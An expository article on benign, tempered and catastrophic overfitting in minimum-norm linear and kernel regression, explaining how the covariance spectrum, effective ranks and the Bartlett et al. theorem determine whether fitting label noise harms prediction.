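# Benign and tempered overfitting: how the covariance spectrum decides whether fitting noise harms prediction

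## What are benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting?

A statistical model overfits when it fits the random errors in its training data along with the underlying pattern. The extreme case is interpolation, where the model reproduces every training label exactly, noise included. As the training set grows, an interpolating model's error on new data may approach the lowest that any predictor can achieve (benign overfitting) or settle at a higher but finite level (tempered overfitting), or its predictions may become worthless (catastrophic overfitting). In linear regression, and in the kernel methods that extend it to curved functions, the eigenvalues of the input covariance largely determine which of these happens.

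In everyday use, "overfitting" implies bad predictions. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) use the word only in its literal sense, to mean a closer fit than one should expect, whether or not the predictions suffer. The phrase "benign overfitting" makes sense only with this literal meaning.

### From a textbook warning to a research problem

Statisticians long treated interpolating noisy data as a mistake. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) quotes as typical a book on nonparametric statistics by Györfi and coauthors, which dismisses one procedure because its output "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory behind this view. If a class of functions has limited capacity (roughly, limited flexibility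 to fit arbitrary labels), then with enough data every function in the class has a training error close to its error on new data. A class that can fit pure noise has too much capacity for this guarantee to be useful.

Deep neural networks are such a class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced each training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, by a random class with probability p. Their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p from 0 to 1. Test error rose steadily with p, so the networks still captured whatever signal remained in the labels. With completely random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. On the original labels, a network with 1.6 million parameters reached 85.75% test accuracy without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).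 The same architecture could fit both the original and the random labels, so its capacity cannot explain the difference in test accuracy.

A model apparently doesn't need depth to fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict well. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel machines, which are much older and simpler than deep networks, to zero or nearly zero training error on six real data sets and two synthetic ones. The kernel machines also predicted well. When they added label noise, test performance fell roughly as a nearly optimal classifier's would. They also proved that, for smooth kernels and noisy labels, the size of the fitted function (its norm) must grow almost exponentially with the amount of data. Most error bounds for kernels depend polynomially on that norm, so they become very large even where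 the kernel machines predicted well.

By then a community of researchers was working on the puzzle. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) dates its emergence to a programme at the Simons Institute in spring 2017. Proofs followed in 2018 for methods that average or join up nearby labels. The 2019 paper studied linear regression, which it called perhaps the simplest setting where one might hope to see the phenomenon, and characterised benign overfitting there by two "effective ranks" of the covariance. Other groups, including Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani, were analysing interpolation in linear models at the same time.

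### Linear regression with more parameters than data

Each training example has an input x, which is a d-dimensional vector with mean zero, and a label y. Suppose y = xᵀθ* + ε, where θ* is the best parameter vector and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². The covariance matrix of the inputs is Σ = E[xxᵀ]. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, called the covariance spectrum, are the variances along those directions.

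Now stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector **y**. If d is larger than n and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many parameter vectors satisfy Xθ = **y**. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**y**

If the only training input is (2, 1), with label 5, then any θ with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 fits it. One such θ is (0, 5), which has length 5. The shortest such θ is (2, 1), with length √5.

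Gradient descent started at θ = 0 finds this vector even though no term in the squared error penalizes the length of θ. The gradient is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by the current prediction error on it. Every step therefore adds multiples of training inputs, and θ always has the form Xᵀα for some list α of n numbers. If the run reaches a perfect fit, then XXᵀα = **y**, which has exactly one solution and gives the formula above. In the example, descent from zero can only move along the line through (2, 1), so it stops at (2, 1). Any other interpolator differs from θ̂ by a vector at right angles to every training input, and hence to θ̂ itself, so by Pythagoras it is longer. From a different starting point, gradient descent ends at the interpolator nearest to the start, as Bartlett and colleagues note in their survey. They also obtain θ̂ by adding a ridge penalty on the squared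 length of θ and letting the penalty shrink to zero, which is why the method is called "ridgeless" regression.

The excess risk of θ̂ is its expected squared error on a new example minus that of θ*. Written in the principal directions, it is

R(θ̂) = Σᵢ λᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

This formula begins to show why the spectrum matters. A parameter error of a given size increases prediction error more in directions where the data vary more, and has almost no effect where they hardly vary.

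Substituting **y** = Xθ* + **ε**, where **ε** lists the noise in the n labels, into the formula for θ̂ splits the error in two:

θ̂ − θ* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**ε** − Pθ*, where P = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The matrix P keeps only what lies at right angles to all the training inputs, the directions about which the sample carries no information. Averaging over the noise removes the cross term and leaves two pieces of excess risk:

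- noise part (variance): σ² · tr[(XXᵀ)⁻²XΣXᵀ], the error that the fitted label noise causes;
- signal part (bias): θ*ᵀPΣPθ*, the error from missing or distorting the true function.

The noise part depends on the inputs and on σ² but not on θ*, which is why much of the theory doesn't require knowing the true function.

### Kernels as linear regression

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), for instance, decays with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth w. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x). In the ridgeless case, the weights solve **K**α = **y**, where **K** is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs.

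The Mercer decomposition turns this into linear regression. It writes the kernel as

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′)

where the eigenfunctions φᵢ satisfy E[K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′)] = λᵢφᵢ(x), with the average taken over x′. They are also orthonormal: E[φᵢφⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Treat √λᵢ·φᵢ(x) as the i-th coordinate of a new input vector, usually an infinitely long one. The inner product of two such vectors is K(x, x′), so the matrix XXᵀ of the previous section is now **K**, and the minimum-norm interpolator in the new coordinates is exactly the ridgeless kernel predictor. The average of the product of coordinates i and j is λᵢ when i = j and 0 otherwise. The kernel's eigenvalues thus take the place of the covariance eigenvalues, an equivalence that Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use to compare their kernel results with the linear theory.

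The equivalence is algebraically exact, but a theorem for the linear model does not automatically hold for a kernel with the same spectrum. Bartlett, Long and their coauthors assume that the coordinates, once rescaled to equal variance, are independent and have light tails. A kernel's eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, but they are all functions of the same x and need not be independent.

The length, or norm, of an interpolator also doesn't determine by itself how well it predicts. Zhang and colleagues solved the n × n system for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. Passing the images through a wavelet transform first cut the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to explanations of deep learning that rely on networks preferring "simple" interpolators,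 such as those with low norm. They object that no theorem connects that simplicity to accurate prediction. Linear regression does have theorems about the minimum-norm interpolator, but they depend on conditions on the covariance, without which that interpolator can predict badly.

### The three regimes

Mallinar and colleagues define the regimes by the limit of Rₙ, a method's expected test error after training on n examples, as n grows. The data distribution is fixed and includes some label noise. R* is the smallest error that any predictor could achieve, which in regression with noise variance σ² is σ².

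| Regime | Regression (squared error) | Classification with C balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rₙ → R* | Rₙ → R* |
| Tempered | Rₙ → a limit above R* but finite | Rₙ → a limit between R* and 1 − 1/C |
| Catastrophic | Rₙ → ∞ | Rₙ → 1 − 1/C |

The value 1 − 1/C is the error rate of random guessing. Every method falls into one of the rows unless Rₙ has no limit. Statisticians already called a method "consistent" if its error tends to R*, so the first row, benign overfitting, is consistency plus interpolation. The table also divides inconsistent methods into tempered and catastrophic. Mallinar and coauthors introduced the middle row because the standard deep networks they trained on noisy labels seemed to belong there.

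Simple curve-fitting methods illustrate all three kinds of overfitting. Each predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, f̂(x) = Σᵢ ωᵢ(x)yᵢ, where the weights depend only on the inputs. The noise part of the excess risk is then σ² times the average of Σᵢ ωᵢ(x)² over new inputs x, so we only need to track how the weights are spread across the training labels.

**A singular kernel smoother is benign.** This method averages the labels of all training inputs within a distance h of x, with weights proportional to ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a). (The "kernel" here is this weighting function, not the K of kernel regression.) The weight becomes infinite as x approaches a training input, so the curve passes through every label. At a typical new input, though, on the order of nh^d neighbours share the weight, so noise contributes a squared error of order σ²/(nh^d). Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does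 data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, proved that if 0 < a < d/2 and h shrinks like n^(−1/(2β+d)), the expected squared distance from the true function falls at least as fast as n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Here β, at most 2, measures how smooth the true function is, and no method can guarantee a better rate over all functions that smooth. Shepard described this kind of interpolator in 1968, and Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak proved one version consistent in 1998. However, according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), later work found that smoothers of this family can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on the parameter that controls how local they are.

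**Piecewise-linear interpolation is tempered.** In one dimension, this method joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. A prediction made a fraction t of the way between two neighbours gives their labels weights 1 − t and t, however many other points there are. The noise part of the error is σ² times the average of (1 − t)² + t² over t between 0 and 1, which comes to (2/3)σ². If the true function is smooth, the signal part vanishes as the points get closer together, so test error tends to σ² + (2/3)σ², and more data never removes the excess. Belkin and colleagues extended the method to d dimensions, using triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues, and showed that the limiting excess is at most 2/(d + 2) times the noise variance. They also observed that in one dimension the minimum-norm interpolator of the Laplace kernel approaches this piecewise-linear curve as the kernel's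 bandwidth grows.

**Fitting n points with a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 leads to catastrophic overfitting.** Exactly one such polynomial passes through n points with distinct inputs. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. At the training inputs the weights are 0 or 1, but between them the weights can be large and have opposite signs. For evenly spaced inputs, the largest weights grow exponentially with n. The error due to noise then grows without limit, so more data makes the predictions worse.

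The definition of each regime concerns predictions at new inputs. At the training inputs, an interpolator returns the noisy labels, so its average squared distance from the true function there is σ² for any n. Bartlett and colleagues use this fact in their survey to explain why the classical bounds cannot detect benign overfitting. Those bounds ignore how the inputs are distributed, so they must also hold when the test inputs are just the training inputs, and therefore can never drop below the noise level. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes the same point in terms of information: benign and tempered interpolators store the same amount of label noise but differ in how much of it affects their predictions at new inputs.

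### Traps in the vocabulary

Papers measure overfitting against different benchmarks. Mallinar and coauthors compare with the best possible predictor, so a method can count as tempered because it cannot represent the true function, even if fitting the noise did no harm. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the "cost of overfitting" as the test error of the ridgeless model divided by that of the same kernel with an optimally tuned ridge penalty, at each sample size. If the kernel suits the problem badly, this ratio may still be close to 1, and interpolation then counts as harmless even though both models predict much worse than the best possible predictor.

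The definitions also differ in other ways. For classification, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* uses "catastrophic" only for a method whose average prediction stays wrong on some fraction of inputs. A classifier whose average prediction stays wrong on just a small fraction of inputs would count as catastrophic under this definition, but Mallinar and coauthors would call it tempered. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) applies the three terms to a different limit, in which the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size and the ratio of the two then goes to infinity.

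"Catastrophic overfitting" also has an unrelated meaning in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. There, the term means that a network trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks partway through training. This can happen even when the labels contain no noise.

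## How can a model fit noise exactly and still predict well?

The minimum-norm interpolator can fit noise with almost no harm to its predictions if its inputs vary strongly in a few directions (the head) and weakly in a great many others (the tail). If the true function depends only on the head, the model learns it much as ordinary regression would. It uses the tail to fit the rest of each label, which is mostly noise, and this part of the fit has very little effect on predictions at new inputs.

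Suppose a model is trained on n = 100 examples with Gaussian inputs. Five input directions, the head, have variance 1 each, and the true function depends only on them. The other 10,000 directions, the tail, have variance 0.0001 each, for a total of 1. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) studied inputs of this kind in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* and called the tail directions "junk features" because they have no bearing on the label.

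### Ridge regression as interpolation

Ridge regression on the five head directions alone minimises ‖**y** − Hβ‖² + γ‖β‖², where H holds the head coordinates of the training inputs, β is the list of five parameters and γ is the penalty. It doesn't fit the labels exactly, but Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues observed in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) that a small change to the inputs turns it into an interpolator without altering any prediction at a new input.

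Give each training example one extra coordinate, equal to √γ for that example and zero for every other input, including all future ones. If the head leaves a residual rᵢ on example i, the model can now fit it by setting the parameter for that example's extra coordinate to rᵢ/√γ. The squared length of the whole parameter vector is then

‖β‖² + Σᵢ rᵢ²/γ

which is the ridge objective divided by γ. So the minimum-norm interpolator on the enlarged inputs has exactly the ridge solution in its head. It fits all the noise in the training labels, yet at a new input the extra coordinates are zero and its prediction is the ridge prediction.

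Real data have no such coordinates, but 10,000 weak random directions come close to supplying them.

### The tail as a ridge penalty

Let W hold the tail coordinates of the training inputs. The matrix in the formula for the interpolator splits in two:

XXᵀ = HHᵀ + WWᵀ

With the extra coordinates, the second term would be exactly γI, where I is the identity matrix. A random tail gives roughly the same matrix. Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is the squared length of one input's tail. Its mean is the sum of the tail eigenvalues, here 1, and it typically varies by about 0.014. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two inputs' tails, a sum of 10,000 products with random signs. These products mostly cancel, so the entry has a typical size of √(Σλᵢ²) = 0.01, where the sum runs over the tail eigenvalues.

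Thousands of small entries could still add up to something large, so we need to check the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. Muthukumar and colleagues use a classical result that the singular values of an n × p matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries lie roughly between √p − √n and √p + √n, which here means between 90 and 110. Squaring these and multiplying by the variance, 0.0001, gives eigenvalues from 0.81 to 1.21. Multiplying any list of 100 numbers by the tail matrix therefore leaves it nearly unchanged.

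Now replace WWᵀ by γI, where γ is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. The head parameters of the interpolator become

β̂ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + γI)⁻¹**y** = (HᵀH + γI)⁻¹Hᵀ**y**

This is ridge regression with the tail sum as an implicit penalty. HᵀH is about n times the head covariance, or about 100 in each of the five directions, and the penalty is 1. The model therefore keeps about 100/101 of each signal coefficient and loses about 1%. Because the error is squared, this loss adds an error of only about 0.01% of the signal's variance.

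In their survey, Bartlett and colleagues call the effect "self-induced regularization" and distinguish it from the implicit regularization of gradient descent. Gradient descent from zero selects the shortest interpolator on any data, but the covariance spectrum determines whether that interpolator resembles a sensible ridge regression.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the resemblance becomes exact for junk features as a total junk variance of γ is divided among more and more directions with n fixed. The expected test error then tends to that of ridge regression on the signal features with penalty γ. If γ grows more slowly than n, the excess risk goes to zero as n increases. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) reports a result of Kobak and coauthors that adding q random predictors, each of variance λ/q, works like a ridge penalty of λ. They called this an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization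 strategy". If the model already has an explicit penalty, the tail sum adds to it, as Tsigler and Bartlett show in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020).

The eigenvalues alone don't guarantee any of this. Suppose one input in a hundred had a tail with a hundred times the usual squared length, and the others had no tail. The covariance would be the same, but the model would have only five parameters to fit the noisy labels of the inputs without tails, and it would fail to fit them. Tsigler and Bartlett rule out such cases by assuming that an input's tail is rarely much shorter than average. Gaussian inputs with a wide tail easily satisfy this assumption.

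### Where the noise goes

Write **r** = **y** − Hβ̂ for the residuals that the head leaves on the training labels. Under the same approximation, the tail parameters are Wᵀ**r**/γ. The tail therefore adds to the prediction at an input x the amount

Σᵢ (overlap of x with xᵢ) · rᵢ/γ

where "overlap" means the inner product of the two inputs' tails. A training input's overlap with itself is the squared length of its tail, about γ, so its own term contributes about rᵢ, which is what the model needs to reproduce the label. A new input has no such partner in the training set. Its overlap with each training input has a random sign and a typical size of √(Σλᵢ²), which is 0.01 against γ = 1. The new prediction picks up about 1% of each residual, some with a plus sign and some with a minus.

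The residuals are mostly noise, with variance close to σ². Because the overlaps are uncorrelated, the variances of the n terms add up:

noise error from the tail ≈ σ² · n Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², with both sums over the tail.

For p tail directions of equal variance, this is σ²n/p, or 0.01σ² here. Estimating the head's five coefficients from 100 noisy labels adds the usual 5σ²/100 = 0.05σ². The noise part therefore totals about 0.06σ², and five sixths of it would also arise in an ordinary regression on the five signal directions, which fits hardly any of the noise.

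The noise is stored in 10,000 parameters of about 0.1σ each, so their total squared length is large, roughly nσ²/γ = 100σ². They do little harm because the inputs vary so little in those directions: multiplying 100σ² by the variance 0.0001 gives 0.01σ² again. This is also why a bound based only on the norm cannot explain the result. For junk features, Zhou and colleagues considered all predictors with a norm no larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolator. The largest gap between training and test error among these predictors grows without limit as n increases. It stays bounded only if the predictors are also required to interpolate.

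### Two ways to spoil the example

The next table changes the spectrum twice, keeping n = 100 and the five signal directions.

| Input variances | Share of each signal coefficient kept | Noise part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001 | 99% | 0.06σ² |
| 5 of 1 and 150 of 1/150 | over 99% | 1.9σ² |
| 10,005, all equal | 1% | 0.01σ² |

With 150 tail directions, the tail sum is still 1, but WWᵀ is far from the identity. By the same singular-value rule, its eigenvalues run from about 0.03 to 3.3. The prediction error from fitting noise is inversely proportional to these eigenvalues, so the small ones account for most of it. If all of them were 1, the tail would contribute σ²n/p = 0.67σ². For a Gaussian tail, however, the average of one over the eigenvalue is about 3, which suggests an error near 2σ². An approximate formula for test error, used in Zhou and colleagues' 2023 paper on the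 cost of overfitting, gives about 1.9σ² for the whole noise part.

A different interpolator wouldn't help much here, because the problem is that there are too few directions. Muthukumar and colleagues derived the smallest error that any interpolator can have, even one chosen with full knowledge of the true function. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, this minimum error averages σ²n/(d − n − 1). With d = 155, that is 1.85σ², so the minimum-norm interpolator is already close to the best available.

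With 10,005 equal variances, there are enough directions that the noise part falls to about σ²n/d = 0.01σ². But the signal directions now have the same variance as the rest. For each one, the other 10,004 directions form a tail with 10,004 times its variance, while the sample size is only 100. The signal coefficient therefore shrinks to about 100/10,104, or 1%, of its true value, and the model does little better than predicting zero everywhere. Muthukumar and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 5,000 examples and 500 signal features, where the test error approached that of always predicting zero as they added more features of the same variance.

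An example from signal processing explains the loss and lets it be calculated exactly. The features are waves, sampled at n evenly spaced points. A wave of frequency f has the same values at those points as the waves of frequency f + n, f + 2n and so on, which engineers call its aliases. If the model has d frequencies in all, each wave belongs to a group of d/n that look identical on the training data. The shortest parameter vector that fits the data divides any coefficient equally among the group.

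Splitting a noise coefficient into d/n equal parts reduces the sum of squares by a factor of d/n, and for waves of equal variance that sum is the prediction error. The same division badly distorts the signal, because the true wave keeps only n/d of its coefficient and the rest "bleeds" into aliases that match it only at the sampled points. Nothing in the labels identifies which part is noise, so the interpolator divides signal and noise in the same way.

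Unequal variances solve the problem. If the true wave has variance λ₀, it keeps the share

λ₀/(λ₀ + sum of its aliases' variances)

The original example has about 100 tail directions per training point, with a total variance of 0.01. The share is 1/1.01, or 99%, which matches the ridge calculation.

### Wide enough and light enough

The tail needs enough directions to keep the error from fitting noise small, and a small enough total variance that the model still recovers most of the signal. Suppose the tail has p directions of variance v, while the head directions have variance 1. The tail's noise error is about σ²n/p, and the fraction of each signal coefficient lost is pv/(n + pv). So p must be much larger than n, while the total variance pv must be much smaller than n. Both can hold only if v is far below 1. With 100 examples, keeping the noise error to about 1% of σ² and the signal loss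 to about 1% takes at least 10,000 tail directions with a total variance of no more than about 1. The example just meets both limits.

The signal also has to lie in the head. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the model essentially fails to estimate any part of the true function that lies in the tail, so all of that part counts as error.

A heavy tail can harm prediction even when the labels contain no noise. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a stylised case with one strong direction and training inputs whose tails are exactly orthogonal and equally long. One of their examples has 50,000 weak directions, and the strong direction has 100 times the variance of each. At n = 500, the implied penalty equals the strength of the signal in the data, so the interpolator keeps half the signal and its test error is about a quarter of that of predicting zero. The best predictor that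 can be built from the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples. It does this by scaling the signal back up, which also scales up the tail parameters. The larger tail parameters add little error at new inputs, but each training input overlaps fully with its own tail, so the predictions there overshoot the labels. A model that must fit the training data exactly can't make this correction, so it predicts worse.

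In all these examples, a sharp drop in variance shows where the head ends. In most real spectra the eigenvalues decline gradually, so no visible gap separates head from tail. Bartlett and colleagues describe a subtler form of the same tension for these spectra in their 2019 paper. The eigenvalues must fall slowly, so that the noise spreads over many directions, yet their sum must stay small compared with n. In their general theorem, the split between head and tail depends only on the eigenvalues and the sample size.

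## What must the covariance spectrum satisfy for overfitting to be benign?

Bartlett and colleagues answered this question for minimum-norm linear regression in 2019. They split the spectrum at an index k*, which depends only on the eigenvalues and the sample size n. The noise part of the excess risk vanishes if and only if k* becomes negligible compared with n and the variance beyond k* is spread over far more than n directions. The signal part vanishes if the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest is also small compared with n.

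### Effective ranks

The number of tail directions is a poor measure of how thinly the tail spreads noise, because ten directions out of 10,000 may carry nearly all the variance. Bartlett and colleagues use two "effective ranks" instead:

r_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²

All the sums run over the directions after the k-th. The rank r_k is the total variance of the tail divided by its largest eigenvalue. The noise error from the tail, given earlier as σ² · nΣλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², equals σ²n/R_k, so R_k is the number of tail directions with equal variance that would produce the same error.

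If the tail has p equal eigenvalues, both ranks are p. In general,

r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k²

The left inequality holds because no tail eigenvalue exceeds λₖ₊₁, so the sum of squares is at most λₖ₊₁ times the sum. The right one holds because the sum of squares is at least λₖ₊₁². A tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001 comes close to the upper bound. Its eigenvalues sum to 11 and their squares sum to 1.01, so r_k = 11 and R_k ≈ 120, just below 11² = 121. Moving the large eigenvalue into the head raises both ranks to 10,000.

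The threshold index k* marks the earliest cut that leaves a tail with a large enough r_k:

k* = the smallest k ≥ 0 with r_k ≥ bn

Here b is a constant greater than 1. If no k qualifies, k* is infinite. The condition r_k ≥ bn is the same as nλₖ₊₁ ≤ γ/b, where γ is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. In the previous section, γ acted as a ridge penalty, and the model kept a share nλ/(nλ + γ) of the true coefficient in a direction with eigenvalue λ. The tail therefore begins at the first direction where the model would keep at most about 1/(b + 1) of the true coefficient.

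### The theorem

The theorem assumes that inputs and labels have mean zero. The input coordinates along the principal directions, rescaled to variance 1, must be independent and sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some fixed variance σₓ². The label noise y − xᵀθ* must have mean zero at every x, so no nonlinear predictor can beat θ*. The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, with constant σ_y², and have variance at least σ² at every x. Finally, the training inputs must still span n dimensions after any single principal direction is removed. Gaussian data with mean zero satisfy all these assumptions when more than n eigenvalues are positive.

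Under these assumptions there are constants b, c and c₁, which depend only on σₓ, with the following properties. If k* ≥ n/c₁, then

E[R(θ̂)] ≥ σ²/c

If k* < n/c₁, then for any δ < 1 with log(1/δ) < n/c, the excess risk satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(θ̂) ≤ c‖θ*‖²λ₁ · max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

and its expected value satisfies

E[R(θ̂)] ≥ (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_k*)

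The noise part is thus σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*) up to constants, at least when σ_y² is comparable to σ², as it is for Gaussian noise of constant variance. The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy labels, and n/R_k* is the error from the noise that the model fits in the tail.

If k* is at least a constant fraction of n, fitting the noise adds at least a constant times σ² to the prediction error, however large n is. This happens either because the eigenvalues fall so fast that the largest ones in every tail dominate it, or because there are too few directions.

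The next table gives these quantities for the three spectra of the previous section, with n = 100. The theorem guarantees only that some constant b works, so b = 10 is an illustration.

| Input variances | k* | k*/n + n/R_k* | r_0/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 of 1 and 150 of 1/150 | infinite | – | 0.06 |
| 10,005, all equal | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |

For the original spectrum, r_k falls from 6 at k = 0 to 2 at k = 4, then jumps to 10,000 at k = 5, where the tail begins. The formula gives 0.06σ², the same as the direct calculation. With 150 tail directions, no r_k reaches 1,000, and the noise part is large, about 1.9σ². With equal variances, the noise part is tiny. But r_0 is 100 times the sample size, and the model loses 99% of the signal.

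The close agreement in the first row is partly luck, since the theorem leaves c unspecified. We can use the theorem to determine whether the noise part vanishes as n grows, and how fast, but not to predict a test error. It does hold at every finite sample size and for any covariance. Hastie and coauthors instead let the dimension grow in fixed proportion to n and calculated the limiting error.

### The signal term

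The bound on the signal part has a short proof. The signal part is ‖Σ^(1/2)Pθ*‖², where P removes everything in the span of the training inputs. Because PXᵀ = 0, subtracting the sample covariance XᵀX/n from Σ changes nothing:

PΣP = P(Σ − XᵀX/n)P

The signal part is therefore at most ‖θ*‖² times the largest error, over all directions, in estimating the covariance from n inputs. A result on covariance estimation bounds this error by λ₁ times the maximum in the theorem, up to a constant. The ratio r_0/n measures how hard the covariance is to estimate, since r_0 is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

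This bound can be very loose. In the first row of the table, the true loss was about 0.01% of the signal's variance, while √(r_0/n) is 0.24. Later work gives sharper bounds that depend on which directions contain θ*.

Conversely, Bartlett and colleagues prove that if r_0 is at least a constant times n log(1 + r_0), then for any given length, the interpolator fails to learn some θ* of that length. For Gaussian inputs and noise of variance ‖θ*‖²λ₁, its excess risk is at least a constant times ‖θ*‖²λ₁ with probability at least 1/4. A vanishing r_0/n is therefore sufficient for learning every θ* of bounded length, but they prove only that r_0/(n log(1 + r_0)) must vanish. If r_0 grows in proportion to n, for example, r_0/n does not vanish but r_0/(n log(1 + r_0)) does, so the theorem does not settle this case.

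The logarithm comes from a counting argument. We can scale the inputs so that λ₁ = 1 and divide the directions into groups, each with a total variance between 1 and 2. If r_0 is large enough, there are at least on the order of n log n groups. If we consider only parameter vectors whose coefficients are equal within each group, the learner has to find one number per group, and an error in any of them affects predictions. A method that succeeds with noisy labels would also succeed with noiseless labels rounded to multiples of about 1/n, because we can add artificial noise that hides the rounding. But n rounded labels have only about exp(constant × n log n) possible combinations, too few to distinguish all the candidate parameter vectors. Each rounded label carries on the order of log n units of information, which is why the argument requires n log n unknowns and not just n.

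### Benign sequences of covariances

The covariance may change with the sample size, so the asymptotic condition applies to a sequence Σₙ, scaled so that each largest eigenvalue is 1. Bartlett and colleagues call the sequence benign if, as n grows,

r_0/n → 0,  k*/n → 0,  n/R_k* → 0

The limits for k*/n and n/R_k* are necessary as well as sufficient for the noise part to vanish. For r_0 the logarithmic gap remains.

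For a head of far fewer than n directions with fixed variances, and a tail of p directions of variance v, these limits reduce to the conditions of the previous section:

pv ≪ n ≪ p

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) obtains the same two conditions from a different proof that also covers other norms.

### The proof: one term per direction

The noise part of the excess risk is σ² · tr(C) if the noise variance is constant, with

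C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

Everything therefore depends on the size of this trace. For each principal direction i, let zᵢ be the list of the n training inputs' coordinates in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. By assumption the lists are independent of one another. Writing A for XXᵀ,

A = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ and XΣXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ²zᵢzᵢᵀ

so the trace splits into one term for each direction:

tr(C) = Σᵢ λᵢ² · zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ

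The i-th term, times σ², is the prediction error that noise causes through the i-th parameter.

It is hard to estimate these terms directly because A itself contains zᵢ. Let Bᵢ = A − λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ be the same matrix without direction i. Then

A(Bᵢ⁻¹zᵢ) = zᵢ + λᵢzᵢ(zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ) = (1 + λᵢ · zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)zᵢ

Applying A⁻¹ to both sides gives A⁻¹zᵢ as a multiple of Bᵢ⁻¹zᵢ, and taking squared lengths gives

λᵢ² · zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ = λᵢ² · zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻²zᵢ / (1 + λᵢ · zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)²

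This follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change. On the right-hand side, zᵢ is independent of the matrices around it, which makes that side easy to predict.

A rough calculation now gives the answer. Suppose Bᵢ acts on zᵢ like γI, where γ is the tail sum, and replace zᵢᵀzᵢ by its mean, n. The term becomes

nλᵢ²/(γ + nλᵢ)²

If nλᵢ is much larger than γ, direction i contributes about 1/n. If nλᵢ is much smaller than γ, it contributes about nλᵢ²/γ². Summing 1/n over the k head directions gives k/n, and summing nλᵢ²/γ² over the tail gives n/R_k. In the running example, where γ = 1, the five head directions contribute 0.0098 each, and the whole tail contributes another 0.0098. The rest of the proof justifies replacing Bᵢ with γI, up to constant factors.

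### The proof: why the tail matrix is nearly round

Let Aₖ be the part of A that comes from the tail, the sum of λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ over i > k. For a fixed unit vector v of n numbers,

vᵀAₖv = Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ(vᵀzᵢ)²

This is a weighted sum of independent variables with mean 1, so it is close to γ. It deviates from γ by more than about max{λₖ₊₁t, √(tΣλᵢ²)} with probability at most 2e^(−t).

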